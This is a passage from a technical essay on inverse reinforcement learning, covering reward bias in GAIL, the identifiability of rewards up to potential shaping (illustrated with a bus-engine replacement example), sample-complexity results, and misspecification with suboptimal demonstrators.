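A high score can also mislead if episodes can end early. Most software assigns zero reward to every step after the end. If the learned reward is positive at every step, longer episodes collect more of it. If it is negative at every step, the best plan may be to end the episode as soon as possible. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias.

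Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, trace the problem to the formulas that turn GAIL's discriminator D into a reward. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative. In their example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The ideal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. With a discount of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has 2.44, so the learner is rewarded for looping instead of going straight to the goal.

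The other common formula, log D, is never positive. Kostrikov and colleagues note that it might do well even without expert trajectories in tasks where its bias matches the goal. A reward that can take either sign should avoid both biases, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* reports that it does. Kostrikov and colleagues are less optimistic about such rewards, citing AIRL. Early in training, its discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's clumsy behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the learner often ends the episode to avoid them.

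*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks designed to expose the bias. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. Each step gives a reward of +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first task but did worse than random in the second. A third succeeded in the second task but failed in the first. Testing on only one task could therefore have made a broken implementation look correct.

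The simplest protection is to give every episode the same length, so that a robot that falls over stays on the floor until the time is up. Adding a constant to the reward then doesn't change which policy is best. If episodes have to end early, Kostrikov and colleagues suggest adding a final state and learning a reward for it like any other.

Another useful check is a constant-reward control, which trains one policy on a reward of +1 per step and another on −1 per step. If either scores about as well as the policy trained on the learned reward, that policy's score is no evidence that the learned reward captured anything about the demonstrator. The control requires two extra training runs, and published results on tasks that can end early are hard to interpret without it.

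### Rewards that no demonstrations can separate

A reward that passes all these checks may still differ from the true one, partly because the demonstrator never visited some states. In another of Freire and colleagues' tasks, a small tree, the expert starts at the root and always goes to the best leaf, but the learner starts on a different branch. The demonstrations don't show which leaf on that branch is better.

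The ambiguity would remain even with unlimited demonstrations from every state. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. A policy provides only k − 1 independent probabilities per state, because the k probabilities must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. These are the free values f(s) in Belomestny and colleagues' formula.

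The rewards that fit one policy are related by potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. As in AIRL, these terms cancel along a trajectory. All that remains is −Φ(s₀), which no action can change.

Suppose the bus manager replaces 10% of new engines and 40% of worn ones, and the discount factor is 0.9. The potential is 0 for a new engine and 1 for a worn one.

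| Engine and action | Next engine | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, keep | worn | 1.44 | 1.44 + 0.9 = 2.34 |
| New, replace | new | −2 | −2 |
| Worn, keep | worn | −0.35 | −0.35 + 0.9 − 1 = −0.45 |
| Worn, replace | new | −2 | −2 − 1 = −3 |

Both rewards predict replacement rates of exactly 10% and 40%. Assuming a cost of 3 for replacing worn engines gives the shaped reward, so the rewards from the two anchors differ by potential-based shaping.

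Now suppose the company buys engines that never wear out. The original reward predicts the manager will replace 3.1% of them each month, and the shaped reward predicts 1.3%. The log π reward, which is also a shaped version of the original, with the value function as the potential, predicts that the rate will stay at 10%. The old records can't show which prediction is right.

This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' 1999 proof that potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, because their proof applies to rewards that depend on the next state. The extra 0.9 in the first row is a reward for ending up with a worn engine, so nobody would receive it if engines never wore out. A table with one reward per state and action averages over the next states in the original environment, so it gives the 0.9 for keeping the engine, even if the engine never wears out.

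### Learning from a second environment

A final check is to change the conditions and see whether the reward still predicts the demonstrator's behaviour. Economists have insisted on a similar test since Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns of behaviour change when policy changes. Observations from the new conditions can also help determine the reward, since a shaping term that has no effect on choices in one environment usually affects them in another.

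Cao and colleagues make this precise. Suppose that two demonstrators have the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics. Shaping can hide in both environments only if some potentials w and w̃ satisfy

w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second environment. If this forces at least one potential to be constant, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. There are nk equations and only 2n unknowns, so the condition generally holds when actions have sufficiently varied effects. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the exception: identification fails if different potentials in the two environments can produce the same shaped reward.

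For the bus company, any difference in discount factor is enough in principle to tell the original reward from the shaped one. A second manager with a discount factor of 0.5 would replace 29% of worn engines under the original reward and 22% under the shaped one. About 160 monthly records of worn engines would separate these figures by two standard errors. If the second manager's discount factor were 0.85, the figures would be 38.7% and 37.7%, and separating them as clearly would take about 10,000 records. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can be nearly unsolvable in this way, which matters because the policies are always estimates.

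One environment can be enough to identify the reward if there is a deadline. Suppose the bus depot will close on a known date, with no payoff for leftover engines. In the last month the manager has no future to consider, so his choices directly reveal the difference between the immediate rewards of keeping and replacing. Choices in each earlier month also reflect the value of one more month. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the final payoff is known, every state is reachable at a common time and the actions have varied enough effects.

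It is hard to find two people who have the same reward and whose discount factors the analyst knows. It is easier to observe the same people under different dynamics, such as drivers before and after a bridge closes. The analyst still has to assume that the drivers' preferences stayed the same when the bridge closed. If the two sets of choices strongly contradict each other, something in the model is wrong, but the analyst can't tell from the contradiction alone whether it is the shared reward, the dynamics or the model of mistakes.

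### How many demonstrations are enough?

A reward learned from a limited number of demonstrations has some error, even when the reward is identifiable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that for a linear reward and n demonstrations, two errors shrink in proportion to 1/n: the extra relative entropy between the demonstrator's trajectories and the fitted ones, and the squared error in the weights. In most earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning, the error bound shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it would take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

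In large samples with deterministic dynamics and a correct model, the expected relative entropy is about d/2n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of demonstrations. For the Pittsburgh study, with 22 features and about 1,850 training trips, that is 0.006, so more trips would hardly have helped if the model had been right. Predicted routes shared only 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, probably because of something other than too little data, perhaps missing features or the drivers' unpredictability.

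The 1/n rate applies to the squared error of the weights, so their standard error shrinks only as 1/√n. A hundred times as many demonstrations make it ten times smaller.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also weight the error in each direction by its effect on behaviour. With deterministic dynamics, this weighting comes from the covariance matrix of the feature counts, which a team can estimate from trajectories it already has. If some combination of features barely varies, as with the evening driver's minutes plus turns, the demonstrations barely determine the corresponding weights. Such combinations are worth looking for before interpreting any single weight.

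The rate can't be improved when the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct. But the theorem assumes a reward that is linear in fixed features, so it doesn't cover a neural network that learns its own features. It also assumes an exact fit, so it doesn't include the additional error from using sampled trajectories. The paper has no experiments.

The same paper relates two ways of fitting a reward. Min-max fitting finds the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best soft policy, which for a linear reward means matching feature counts. Likelihood fitting maximizes the probability of the recorded actions. The two methods give the same answer with unlimited data, but with a finite set of demonstrations they are guaranteed to agree only if the dynamics are deterministic. Otherwise their losses differ by the total luck in the recorded trajectories, Σ luckₜ, which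 is also the difference between the causal model and the trajectory formula.

A short record, such as the driver's ten gambles with seven wins, can reflect luck that would average out over a longer one. Min-max fitting chooses a reward to match those wins, while likelihood fitting depends only on how often the driver gambled. But when outcomes are random, the likelihood loss is generally no longer convex, so training can get stuck. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can use the data as efficiently as possible and still run in reasonable time.

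### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The identification results assume that demonstrators follow the soft policy exactly, with a known discount factor and known dynamics. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) say it is well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, and set out to characterise exactly which errors each model tolerates. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they prove that a very wide class of models can't guarantee accurate inference if the observed policy, the discount factor or the dynamics are even slightly misspecified.

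Potential shaping helps explain why. Suppose the bus manager's discount is 0.9 and the analyst assumes 0.91. If the analyst adds a potential of 1,000 for worn engines, the reward still fits the records perfectly under the assumed discount. Under the true discount, the manager gets an extra reward of (0.91 − 0.90) × 1,000 = 10 every time they keep an engine, so the reward predicts almost no replacements. With a potential of −1,000, it predicts that the manager will replace nearly every engine.

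These are worst cases among all the rewards that fit, and a sensible method would avoid potentials of 1,000. With the replacement cost anchored at 2, assuming a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9 only moves the reward for keeping a new engine from 1.44 to 1.57. So the theorems are a good reason to distrust a reward presented without explaining how the method chose it from the many that fit. They are weaker evidence against methods with a good anchor, although the anchor can be wrong too.

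Maximum entropy tolerates some imperfection in demonstrators because the entropy bonus lets the model treat poor actions as random mistakes, as Gleave and Toyer explain. This tolerance fails when most of the demonstrators make the same mistake.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove this with a single choice between two actions, A and B, where A is truly better. One good demonstrator almost always picks A, and several bad ones always pick B. The analyst fixes a reliability β for each demonstrator, then fits one shared reward function in which the rewards for A and B are non-negative and add up to 1.

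Suppose the good demonstrator picks A 99% of the time and has reliability β = 5, while the bad ones have β = 0.1, so the model treats them as nearly random. With 50 bad demonstrators, the fitted reward for B is still higher than the reward for A. With 103, it is higher by at least 0.9 out of a possible 1. Enough bad demonstrators can outweigh the good one for any positive values of β fixed in advance, because each choice of B then counts as some evidence that B is better. The proof doesn't cover methods that estimate β together with the reward, which might learn to ignore the bad demonstrators.

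Kim and colleagues instead ask for an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and keep only the rewards that satisfy every limit. In the example, a limit of 0.01 for the good demonstrator rules out any reward that puts B more than about 0.01 above A, however many other demonstrators pick B. But a reward that gives A and B equal value also satisfies the limits, so the method needs another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues choose the one that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline policy.

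They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the true best policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.39 to 0.04 with their method, but only from 0.56 to 0.55 with maximum entropy. With 20 demonstrators, only one uses any given portal, so this is close to the worst case for a method that pools the data.

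A test with a language model had a similar result. Each of five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The maximum-entropy fit ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 32% of the time, and the new method did so 70% of the time.

The grid comparison is somewhat unfair to maximum entropy, because every demonstrator had β = 1 and the baseline, as defined, requires the rewards to sum to 1 over the whole grid. The model may therefore have been unable to represent a competent demonstrator. The new method also needs limits that analysts seldom know, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them when they are unknown.

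When several people provide demonstrations, it makes sense to fit a separate reward to each person, or to each group if individuals have too few trajectories, before pooling the data. If these rewards make very different predictions, a pooled fit will mostly reflect whoever supplied the most data. Deciding whom to trust then requires information from outside the demonstrations, such as test scores, patient outcomes or the judgement of someone who knows the task.
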